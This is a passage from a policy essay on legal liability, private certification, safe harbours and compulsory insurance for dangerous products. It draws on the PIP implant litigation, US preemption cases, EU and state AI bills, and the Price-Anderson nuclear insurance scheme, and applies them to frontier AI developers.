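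French courts disagreed for a decade over whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found it liable, an appeal court reversed the decision, and in 2018 France's highest civil court ordered a new appeal. The lawyer for a victims' association then told Le Quotidien du Médecin that 400,000 women might claim about €15,000 each, or €6 billion in total.

The deciding evidence eventually came from PIP's purchase records. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) found that they showed an obvious mismatch, over several years, between the gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made. Checking them would have led to unannounced inspections, which would have exposed the fraud. A month earlier, the appeal court in Versailles had found in TÜV's favour. In May 2021 a Paris court held TÜV partly liable but rejected many of the claims.

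The Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, settled the main question in May 2023. It held that the gel purchases, along with repeated problems in sterilisation and complaint handling, were warning signs that justified an unannounced visit. It held TÜV's French subcontractor liable too, because its auditors had played down the problems they found. Rulings against TÜV could be consistent with the EU Court's judgment, despite TÜV's argument that they conflicted, because that court had required notified bodies to investigate signs of trouble. The dispute was really about whether there had been such signs.

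American victims cannot usually sue the government for a certifier's mistakes. A fire on a Varig Airlines Boeing 707 killed 124 people in 1973, and claimants alleged that the FAA's predecessor had certified the aircraft although its lavatory waste bins did not meet a fire safety rule. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court barred the claims because the law that allows suits against the government makes an exception for discretionary acts. Congress had left the FAA to decide how to use its limited staff, and the agency had chosen to check only some items. The court did not want judges to "second-guess" such policy choices.

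The immunity does not protect an agency that ignores a specific legal requirement, because the agency has no discretion to do so, as the Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a case about a polio vaccine. Immunity can therefore depend on whether the law requires a particular test or leaves the choice to the regulator. It remains broad for certification decisions. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), an appeals court applied it to an FAA inspector's original certification of an aircraft.

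Private certifiers in the United States do not have this protection. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval had persuaded her to buy them. A bystander hurt by a certified product would have a harder case because they would not have relied on the seal.

### Careful certifiers and timid ones

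Liability gives a certifier a reason to check products more carefully, but it may also lead the certifier to refuse safe ones. Suppose a certifier earns $200,000 for assessing a device that would bring patients $50 million in benefits. Even after a careful check, the device has a one in 1,000 chance of a hidden defect that would cause $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million, far less than the benefits, so the device should be on the market. But a certifier that had to pay for all the harm would, on average, lose money by approving it unless the fee rose above $1 million. A large manufacturer might pay that, but a small one might have to abandon the device.

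Under a negligence rule, a certifier that had checked carefully could approve the device for the ordinary fee. The French courts applied a rule of this kind when they held TÜV liable for missing warning signs rather than for issuing a certificate that turned out to be wrong. Certifiers are more likely to refuse too often if nobody knows what a careful check involves. Kolstad and colleagues studied this uncertainty, which would affect the first certifiers of frontier models. A small evaluator would also be unable to pay the damages from a catastrophe. Neither the PIP litigation nor the Gujarat experiment measured how often certifiers wrongly refuse, so the size of this problem is unknown.

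Regulators can make certifiers more careful without relying on courts. Gujarat's bonus rewarded accurate readings, so auditors had little reason to exaggerate pollution, whereas damages for wrongful approval punish only leniency. Rules can also change faster than case law. In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years, and in 2017 the EU made such visits compulsory at least once every five years. The final French ruling on TÜV came in 2023. The lawsuits did, however, compensate some patients and make public auditors' records that would otherwise have stayed private.

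### Separating the inspector from the investigator

Courts may also help keep certifiers honest because the two are independent. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares a single body that inspects companies before accidents and investigates afterwards with two separate bodies. In its model, a careless company saves money but is more likely to have an accident. If no accident happens, the company receives a reward, which could represent future business, unless an inspector has reported its carelessness. An inspector who discovers the carelessness may therefore be offered a bribe, or a future job, to keep quiet. To prevent this, the government must reward an honest report at least as well as the company would reward silence.

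The argument depends on larger bribes being harder to hide and therefore losing more of their value. Suppose the inspector's silence is worth $100,000 to the company, and a bribe of that size loses a fifth of its value because it has to be hidden. If one body does both jobs, the company can pay the same bribe whatever happens later, and the bribe is worth $80,000 to the inspector.

With separate bodies, an honest investigator might discover the bribe after an accident. If the chance of this is 20 per cent, the company can arrange to pay the bribe only in the other 80 per cent of cases, and can then afford $125,000. If a bribe that large loses a quarter of its value, the inspector would receive $93,750 when it is paid, or $75,000 on average. The government can therefore keep the inspector honest for $5,000 less than with a single body. If every bribe lost the same share of its value, separation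 would make no difference.

In the model, the company has no money left to pay fines after an accident, so an investigation cannot punish it. A single body that handled both inspection and investigation would have no reason to investigate, but with separate bodies there is a reason, because the chance of exposure makes the earlier inspection harder to corrupt. Courts and accident investigators can therefore be useful even after a catastrophe that bankrupts the company responsible.

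Hiriart and colleagues cite Canada, whose Department of Transport once set aviation safety rules, ran airports and air traffic control, and investigated accidents. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate safety board. A separate body costs money to run, and Hiriart and colleagues assume that the two bodies do not collude and, at first, that the company expects the investigator to be honest. If the company could bribe the investigator as well, the government would have to pay both, and separation would be better only under narrower conditions, such as when inspections before accidents are frequent.

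The model fits the Gujarat auditors better than the FAA because it concerns an inspector who knows about the carelessness and hides it. Much of the FAA's failure came from not knowing. The closest match in the MAX case is the Boeing employees who acted for the agency and did not report the simulator result. An outside investigator can deter such silence only with access to the records. French courts examined TÜV's audits in detail, but under *Varig*, American courts cannot judge many of the FAA's own choices. In the MAX case, Congress and the Inspector General examined those choices instead.

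## What a certificate counts for in court

A company sued over a certified product will usually cite the certificate in its defense. Depending on the law, the certificate may help the company slightly, shift the burden of argument to the victim, or end the case. Companies know the rule before they decide how careful to be, so the rule affects how many accidents happen as well as who pays for them.

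### From evidence to immunity

Breaking a safety rule hurts a company in court more reliably than following one helps it. American courts that treat a violation as negligence in itself do so only if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the classic English case on this point, *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner ignored an order to carry livestock in pens, and a storm washed a customer's sheep overboard. The customer could not base a claim on the missing pens because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading. The same limit would apply to many AI rules. A developer that fails to publish a safety framework breaks California's frontier AI law, but someone harmed by its model would probably still have to show that the developer was careless with the model itself.

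Following a rule normally counts only as evidence of care. A jury may still find that a careful company would have done more, especially if the rule is out of date. Courts treat common industry practice in much the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather reports, even though the industry had not generally adopted such radios.

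Some legislatures give compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a maker is not liable if its product met the mandatory federal safety standard for the risk in question. The victim can overcome this presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the maker withheld information from the agency that set it. Michigan went further for medicines. From 1996, a drug company there could not be held liable for a drug that the FDA had approved, with narrow exceptions such as fraud on the agency. The state repealed the law in 2023.

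Preemption gives a company the strongest protection, because federal law displaces the state law the victim is suing under. A state can repeal its own compliance defence, as Michigan did, but it cannot undo preemption.

### How much care a defence removes

Shavell's worked example shows how much depends on whether meeting a standard protects a company from damages. Shavell assumed it did not. For companies with $80,000 of assets and a 90 per cent chance of being sued, the best standard to combine with liability required $70 of care, and the most dangerous company spent $88.82.

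The table compares this with two stronger legal effects. The presumption in the second row is assumed to halve the chance that victims recover anything.

| What meeting the standard does | Standard | Care taken by the most dangerous company | Its chance of an accident | Average cost of care and harm per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it is only a floor | $70 | $88.82 | 1 in 7,200 | $94.73 |
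| Creates a presumption of care | $70 | $81.89 | 1 in 3,600 | $98.77 |
| Gives a full defence | $70 | $70 | 1 in 1,097 | $120.15 |
| Gives a full defence | $86.12 | $86.12 | 1 in 5,500 | $96.12 |

If meeting a $70 standard gives a company a full defence, no company has a reason to spend more, and the most dangerous one becomes more than six times as likely to have an accident. The defence does little damage if the regulator raises the standard to $86.12, the best figure for regulation alone (last row). Most of the loss comes from giving full protection to companies that meet a standard designed as a minimum.

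Where victims sue only half the time and companies have $60,000, a full defence for companies that meet the $86.12 standard does not weaken prevention, because liability added nothing beyond that standard. A defender of safe harbours could apply this reasoning to catastrophic AI risks, where developers could pay for only a fraction of the harm. The argument is sound for prevention, but only if the standard is as demanding as the one a well-informed regulator would impose without liability.

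Most proposals for AI would make certification voluntary, so companies would choose whether to apply. In the example with $80,000 of assets, the company with the least potential harm spends $68.02 on care and expects to pay $10 in damages. Its total of $78.02 is less than the $86.12 price of full protection, so it would not apply. The most dangerous company expects to bear $98.82, so it would. If the certificate costs nothing beyond the care it requires, every company that could cause more than about $22,000 of harm would apply. Those that could cause between $22,000 and $61,000 would become more careful, and those above $61,000 would become slightly less careful. A voluntary safe harbour can therefore attract the companies that most need checking, but how safe they become depends on the standard.

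### American devices and drugs

Medicine is the best American test of these rules, because Congress wrote a preemption clause for medical devices but none for prescription drugs. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has had to decide which devices face federal requirements specific enough to block a lawsuit.

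In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker wire failed. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the wire through the 510(k) procedure, which asks whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The court allowed Lohr's claims because the FDA had compared the wire with older products and had not required a particular design, so a jury could find the design careless without contradicting the agency. A 510(k) review took about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 hours for full premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to give the FDA reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

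*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that had passed the longer review, premarket approval. It burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that federal law displaced the Riegels' claims. After premarket approval, a manufacturer may not change a device in ways that affect safety without the FDA's permission, and a verdict that the design was negligent would in effect require such a change. Justice Scalia added that the FDA weighs the patients a design saves against those it injures, while a jury sees only the injured patient.

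Patients can still sue over a fully approved device in two ways. They can sue the manufacturer if it departed from what the FDA approved, because that claim enforces the federal requirement without adding to it. An update outside an AI device's approved change plan could support such a claim. Patients can also sue the doctor. But they generally cannot sue a company for deceiving the FDA, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that policing such fraud is the agency's job. If Boeing had been a device maker, the families could not have based a civil claim on its concealment from the certifier.

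FDA approval has protected drug makers less than device makers, although the agency reviews new drugs at least as thoroughly as devices. The musician Diana Levine lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, and a Vermont jury found the drug's warning inadequate even though the FDA had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three, because FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have rejected a stronger one. The court also observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, while manufacturers had better access to information about their own.

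Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*, the court protected makers of generic drugs from similar claims because they must copy the brand-name label. The two cases tie liability to control, so a company that may fix a danger without asking permission can be sued for leaving it in place. AI developers are in Wyeth's position, since they can change a model or its safeguards in days and are the first to see evidence of misuse. This is a good reason not to let a certificate issued at release settle what a developer should have done a year later.

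Almost every AI device in American hospitals falls under *Lohr*. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had about 1,250 entries in mid-2025. Roughly 97 per cent came through 510(k), and most of the others through a procedure for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Fewer than one in 100 had full premarket approval. A patient whose tumour the software missed can therefore usually sue the software's maker, which can use the FDA's clearance as evidence in its defence. The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and that an earlier diagnosis would have made a difference.

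### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union has kept liability for certified products and made it easier to enforce. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, imposes strict liability. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. American courts still disagree about whether product liability covers software.

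Suppose that a hospital's AI software misses a patient's tumour. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the software was defective in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
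- the harm came from an obvious malfunction in normal use

If the evidence is still too technical for the patient to prove a defect or its link to the injury, showing that each is likely can be enough for a court to presume them. The manufacturer may then try to rebut the presumption.

The second situation extends the American rule on broken safety regulations to a system in which liability does not depend on carelessness, and it keeps the limit from *Gorris v. Scott*. Compliance gives the manufacturer much less protection. A court takes safety rules into account when it decides what the public was entitled to expect, but a certificate from a notified body is not a defence. Compliance lets the manufacturer avoid liability only if the law *required* the feature that made the product defective.

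A manufacturer can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may abolish this defence. This defence is the most likely to matter for AI, because developers often cannot predict what a new model will do. Another defence is that the defect arose after the product left the manufacturer's control. This will seldom help with software, because a company that can still send updates remains responsible for a bad update or a missing security fix. The company also cannot reduce what it owes the victim by blaming a hacker who exploited the defect.

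Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, lost data and damaged property, except property used only for work. Companies cannot claim, so the factory whose computers the escaped worm ruined would get nothing. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, whose rules on disclosure and causation would have helped claimants who had to prove fault. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so these claimants depend on the ordinary law of each country.

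The presumption for broken safety rules also covers fewer rules for now than the Commission once planned. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, testing and human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and Parliament and the Council both backed new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, such as medical devices. Until then, a claimant has to point to older rules, such as those on medical devices or vehicles. Where none exist, the claimant has to rely on the other presumptions.

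### California: from immunity to evidence

American legislators have proposed moving in the opposite direction, by protecting AI companies from lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. California's SB 813 included such protection, though later versions offered less. Under the first full version, of March 2025, the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) explains that a certificate in force when the injury occurred would have been a defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct.

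The protection covered both the developer of a certified product and the businesses that used it. The committee imagined a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Users would also have had a reason to avoid investigating a certified product, since knowing about a danger might make their conduct look intentional.

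Supporters saw the defence as a way to get companies to accept outside scrutiny. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies, and that independent experts could keep standards up to date while remaining accountable to the state. Companies would volunteer, they said, to get the protection. The committee replied that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough incentive. A coalition of advocacy groups instead wanted the state to require developers to submit to regulation, as makers of other dangerous products must.

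The certifiers would have had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The only penalty for a bad certifier was losing its designation, which the attorney general could revoke if a certified product caused significant harm. Revoking it would not have helped anyone already injured.

Certifiers would have had to check that developers exercised "heightened care", but nobody had defined the term. The attorney general could accept or reject a certifier's plan but not modify it, so the standard would have depended largely on what the private certifiers proposed. Supporters could present heightened care as a higher standard than negligence, and if it were, the loss would be small, as in the last row of the table.

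The author agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with contrary evidence. This was a large concession, because a victim suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and any serious claim would include evidence of it. The presumption would also not have affected product liability claims that do not depend on care. It would have helped developers mainly through the effect on a jury of hearing that an official scheme had approved the product.

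Even the presumption was dropped from the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), which analyzes the bill as it stood in July, does not list the presumption among its provisions. The legislature passed the final version by 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the governor signed it on 9 September 2026.

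Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers need not hire one. If they are sued, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already treat compliance with good standards as evidence of care, so the statute gives developers little new. Auditors may take payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result. They still have a reason to please companies that might hire them again.

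### Protection in return for publication

Two other bills offered developers more protection and required less of them. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model and its performance, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to tell professionals the product's limits and known ways of failing, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th)*. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

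Senator Lummis's office argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* that differing state rules create legal uncertainty and discourage investment, even where trained professionals use AI tools responsibly. The argument has some merit, since a doctor with accurate information about a tool is often well placed to catch its mistakes, and the patient could still sue the doctor. But the doctor cannot inspect or repair the model, so the bill would leave liability with the party that has less control over the danger. It could also reverse *Lohr* for much medical software, because publishing documents could give a developer the immunity that a device maker now gets only through full premarket approval.

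Illinois's SB 3444 applied the same idea to catastrophes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have covered "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime for a person. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had done two things:

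- published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- published a report summarising its risk assessments when it released the model

Nobody had to check the protocol or find the model safe. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by signing an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models, but the models did not have to do well in the evaluation. Developers could redact what they published to protect trade secrets and security.

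Oddly, the thresholds would have let families sue a developer for negligence if its carelessly released model helped someone make a toxin that killed 20 people, but not if the toxin killed 200. The Future of Life Institute's bill sets almost the same thresholds but imposes *strict* liability above them.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI backed the bill, arguing that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil said the bill offered near total protection in exchange for very weak requirements. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, pointed out that recklessness is an unusually low bar for highly dangerous activities, where the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter. A supporter of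 the bill could answer that a developer that knew of a serious danger and ignored it would still be liable, but proving this would require internal records, which the bill gave victims no new way to obtain.

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour. It explained that it had backed SB 3444 as a step towards harmonised national standards and had said nothing about the liability provision (Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*). On 22 May the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). The legislature instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed. It requires the largest developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028 and gives them no liability shield in return, but it does not let victims sue over violations (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

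### How strong the case for a safe harbour is

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it gives developers certainty about what courts will demand. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, doubt about this distorts the level of care. A clear standard would help a small company that cannot afford years of litigation. It might also encourage developers to look for dangers, because their test results would do them less harm in court.

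A legislature can provide most of this certainty without granting immunity. If it publishes a standard and lets courts treat compliance as evidence of care, companies learn roughly what care requires, and victims can still show that a particular developer knew more than the standard assumed. Some uncertainty remains because a jury may disagree with the regulator. This is useful when the standard is out of date, but harmful when the jury understands the technology less well than the regulator did.

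Legal protection in return for publishing a safety plan is harder to justify. Publishing a plan takes little effort and proves only that the plan exists. A requirement to publish therefore resembles a very low standard in Shavell's model, where a full defence for meeting such a standard gives the worst outcome. Publication does help outsiders criticise a developer, and it lets courts judge the developer's conduct against its promises, but a safe harbour would keep many of those cases out of court.

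Developers need some reward for seeking voluntary certification, however, and lawmakers can match that reward to what the certifier actually checked. An auditor who confirms that a laboratory protects its model weights has good evidence about the risk of theft but very little about whether the model will deceive its users. A presumption limited to weight security would encourage audits without excusing failures that nobody examined. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Riegel* and *Lohr* between devices that the FDA studied closely and devices that it only compared with others.

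### Federal law could settle the question

Congress could override these state choices. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September 2026 on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and displace state AI laws. In the House, a discussion draft published in June would displace, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would leave in place state rules on how people use AI and general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes. A companion bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations.

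Whether people can still sue will depend on the wording of any clause that displaces state law. The medical device statute in *Riegel* mentions only state "requirements", but the Supreme Court counted ordinary negligence claims among them. If Congress displaced state requirements for model development without an exception for common-law claims, a judge could dismiss a suit over careless training or testing even if no federal body had examined the model. Congress could avoid this by expressly preserving such claims, or by displacing them only where a regulator has reviewed the precise risk that caused the harm.

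Some Democrats want to strengthen lawsuits instead. On 7 October a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

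## Insurance as a link between the regulator and the courts

Making it easier to sue AI developers will not help victims much if the developers cannot pay. A legislature can solve part of this problem by requiring companies to hold liability insurance before they operate, as Britain does for drivers and Texas for many oil producers. The regulator checks that the company is insured, and the courts decide what the company owes. Because the insurer will have to pay, it has its own reason to examine the company before anyone is hurt.

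### How a duty to insure works

In Shavell's example, a company with $30,000 of assets could cause $100,000 of harm. Without insurance, it spends $80.06 on care, which leaves a 1 in 3,000 chance of an accident. If the law requires $100,000 of cover, and the insurer can see how careful the company is and charges what it expects to pay in claims, every precaution lowers the premium. The company then does best by spending $92.10 on care and $10 on insurance, and the chance of an accident falls to 1 in 10,000. On average, this costs the company about $12 more than going without cover, so it would not buy the policy voluntarily.

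Insurance could make accidents more likely if the insurer could not observe how careful each company was and charged them all the same premium. An insured company would then lose nothing in an accident and have no financial reason to prevent one, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making customers bear the first part of any loss, inspecting them, and covering only those who take certain precautions. They can also refuse cover, which stops a company from operating where the law requires insurance. In that case, the insurer acts much like a private certifier.

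An insurer has better incentives than Gujarat's auditors had, because it loses money if it passes a dangerous plant. It also has less reason than a certifier to reject a useful but risky product, because it can charge for the risk as well as for the inspection. The premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the danger, not the company's. The overconfident developer in the earlier example expected its system to earn $10 million and do $6 million of harm. An insurer that expected $15 million of harm would charge at least that much, so the developer would not release the system.

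### When insurers fail to reduce risk

Insurance prevents accidents only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurers can help most in preventing large accidents that injure outsiders, because customers put little pressure on companies to prevent those. Trout works for a company that insures AI.

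An insurer cannot set a useful price for a danger it has not thought of. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, after which they excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout finds that insurers do fairly well with dangers they recognise but cannot measure precisely. Frontier AI poses some dangers of this kind and probably others that nobody has recognised.

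Insurers also limit what they will pay. The largest policies are in the low billions of dollars, and Trout estimates that no company can assemble more than about $20 billion of cover. An insurer that owes at most $2 billion loses as much in a $2 billion accident as in a $2 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to prioritize preventing the larger accident.

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Houses in different towns rarely burn down on the same day, but a flaw in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Insurers protect themselves from such losses with low limits and exclusions, which leave the worst cases uncovered.

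Competition can also weaken insurers' efforts to reduce harm. An insurer entering a new market may charge too little to win customers and collect data on claims. If an insurer pays for safety research, its rivals can offer lower prices to the customers it has made safer. Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm, by helping customers win lawsuits. In a negligence system, courts often judge care by industry practice, so an insurer that covers a whole industry may gain from keeping that industry's safety practices lax. Trout therefore prefers to combine compulsory insurance with strict liability.

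### Nuclear power: a licence and a shared pool

Owners of American nuclear plants need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and must also carry insurance. A first operating licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC can extend it by 20. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) lists 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, which generate about a fifth of the country's electricity.

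In the 1950s companies were reluctant to build reactors even if they could get a licence, because they feared ruinous claims and could not buy enough insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which guaranteed money for victims and limited what the industry would owe. The table shows the current sums for large reactors, as set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

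| Source of money after an accident | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Deferred premiums | Owners of all large reactors, equally | $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge of 5 per cent on those premiums | The same owners | About $750 million in total |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

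The average premium for a site's $500 million policy was about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3 per cent of the cover. Owners pay the deferred premiums only if an accident at any site exhausts that site's policy. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years. The calculation uses 95 reactors because a closed one in California still belongs to the scheme.

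The Act also channels liability through the site's policy, which covers the owner and anyone else who may have contributed to the accident, apart from the federal government. The policy would pay even if a supplier's faulty valve were to blame. Victims do not have to work out which company to sue, and insurers do not have to set aside money for the same accident under several policies. After a severe release of radiation, the owner and its insurers give up most of their legal defences. A farmer with contaminated land would then have to prove that the damage came from the plant, but not that anyone had been careless. Someone who develops cancer years later would still find it difficult to prove the cause.

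Critics see the cap as a subsidy, because owners do not insure against the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster, which involved releases from three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, counting each reactor as a separate incident. Supporters say that victims have a guaranteed source of money and may receive it sooner than in ordinary litigation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, well within the site's own policy, and no American accident has yet required the deferred premiums.

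In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065. The NRC had recommended an extension of only ten years, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new reactor designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Some of those designs fall outside the shared pool. A reactor below 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of private cover, and the government pays for damage above that cover, up to a total liability limit of $560 million. Private insurers and other owners therefore have less at stake in the smallest new reactors than in the old ones.

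### How owners came to monitor each other

The deferred premiums make each owner partly responsible for every other owner's accidents. Suppose each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an accident that would exhaust the pool. Halving that chance at one reactor would save the owner of any other reactor about $7,900 a year on average, which is too little to pay for an inspector. It would save the owners of all 94 other reactors about $740,000 a year in total, so they have a financial reason to share one.

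After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout (2024) explains in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that a plant owner must join the institute to belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by its customers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance to pay for cleaning up after an accident, and only this insurer provides it. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute reported this to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

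The mutual also carries part of the liability to the public, with a 27 per cent share of each liability policy in 2019 according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a study for the NRC (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021). An owner's safety record therefore affects the other owners financially even when an accident's costs are well below the level that triggers the deferred premiums.

It is hard to say how much of this mutual supervision the pool itself caused. Trout also credits peer pressure, dependence on public trust and the constant threat of tougher regulation. A second serious accident could have threatened the future of the whole industry, which would have cost most owners far more than $158 million per reactor.

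### Compensation and prevention

Price-Anderson is an awkward model for someone who, like Weil, values liability chiefly as a way to prevent catastrophes, because much of the Act concerns compensation. When sending Congress the 2021 study, the NRC's chairman described the Act's public benefit as the prompt and equitable resolution of claims (Hanson, 2021). The deferred premium is the same for a well-run reactor as for a badly run one. The government once indemnified large reactors as well, for a fee based on their maximum power output. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that such a fee could reward no precaution except building a smaller plant.

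One reply is that private insurers reward care. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to premiums for poorly rated plants. Its ratings broadly agree with the assessments of the NRC and the owners' institute. The insurers may also have estimated the risk of an accident more accurately than the government. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government's best-known estimate was once every 20,000 years. A later study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer. Part of their accuracy may be accidental, because insurers charge extra when they are uncertain, which raises the risk implied by their premiums.

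The private share of the burden also grew, and the federal indemnity for large reactors effectively ended in 1982, once the owners' pool and private insurance together exceeded it. Most of the growth came from the owners. The insurers' limit was $60 million in 1957, about $546 million in 2019 prices, so today's $500 million limit is no increase in real terms.

This evidence is stronger for insurers' ability to recognise dangerous plants than for their ability to make plants safer, because the NRC was inspecting the same plants and could shut them down. A legislature that copied the insurance rules for frontier AI but not the licensing requirement would leave out the part of the nuclear system that most directly prevents accidents.

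### What insurers offer AI companies

Frontier developers would have trouble finding the kind of insurance that nuclear plants have. Trout's 2025 article reports that few liability or cyber policies mentioned AI. Insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the small losses so far, such as those from false information or copyright infringement, partly because courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers have begun to remove this ambiguity. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Other insurers have begun to sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures.

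Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before these changes. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so a developer sued over an attack on the electricity grid would probably have to pay from its own assets. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for an annual premium of about 6 to 10 per cent of that amount, which is at least 20 times the rate for a nuclear site. They might not offer cover much above $500 million.

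Trout argues that a general duty to insure AI would change little. Insurers would concentrate on small claims and exclude catastrophes, and the largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent. Trout would instead require the few frontier developers to hold at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes from a financially strong insurer other than a captive. Developers could form a mutual insurer, as nuclear reactor owners did. If they did not, the state could make insurance companies create a pool.

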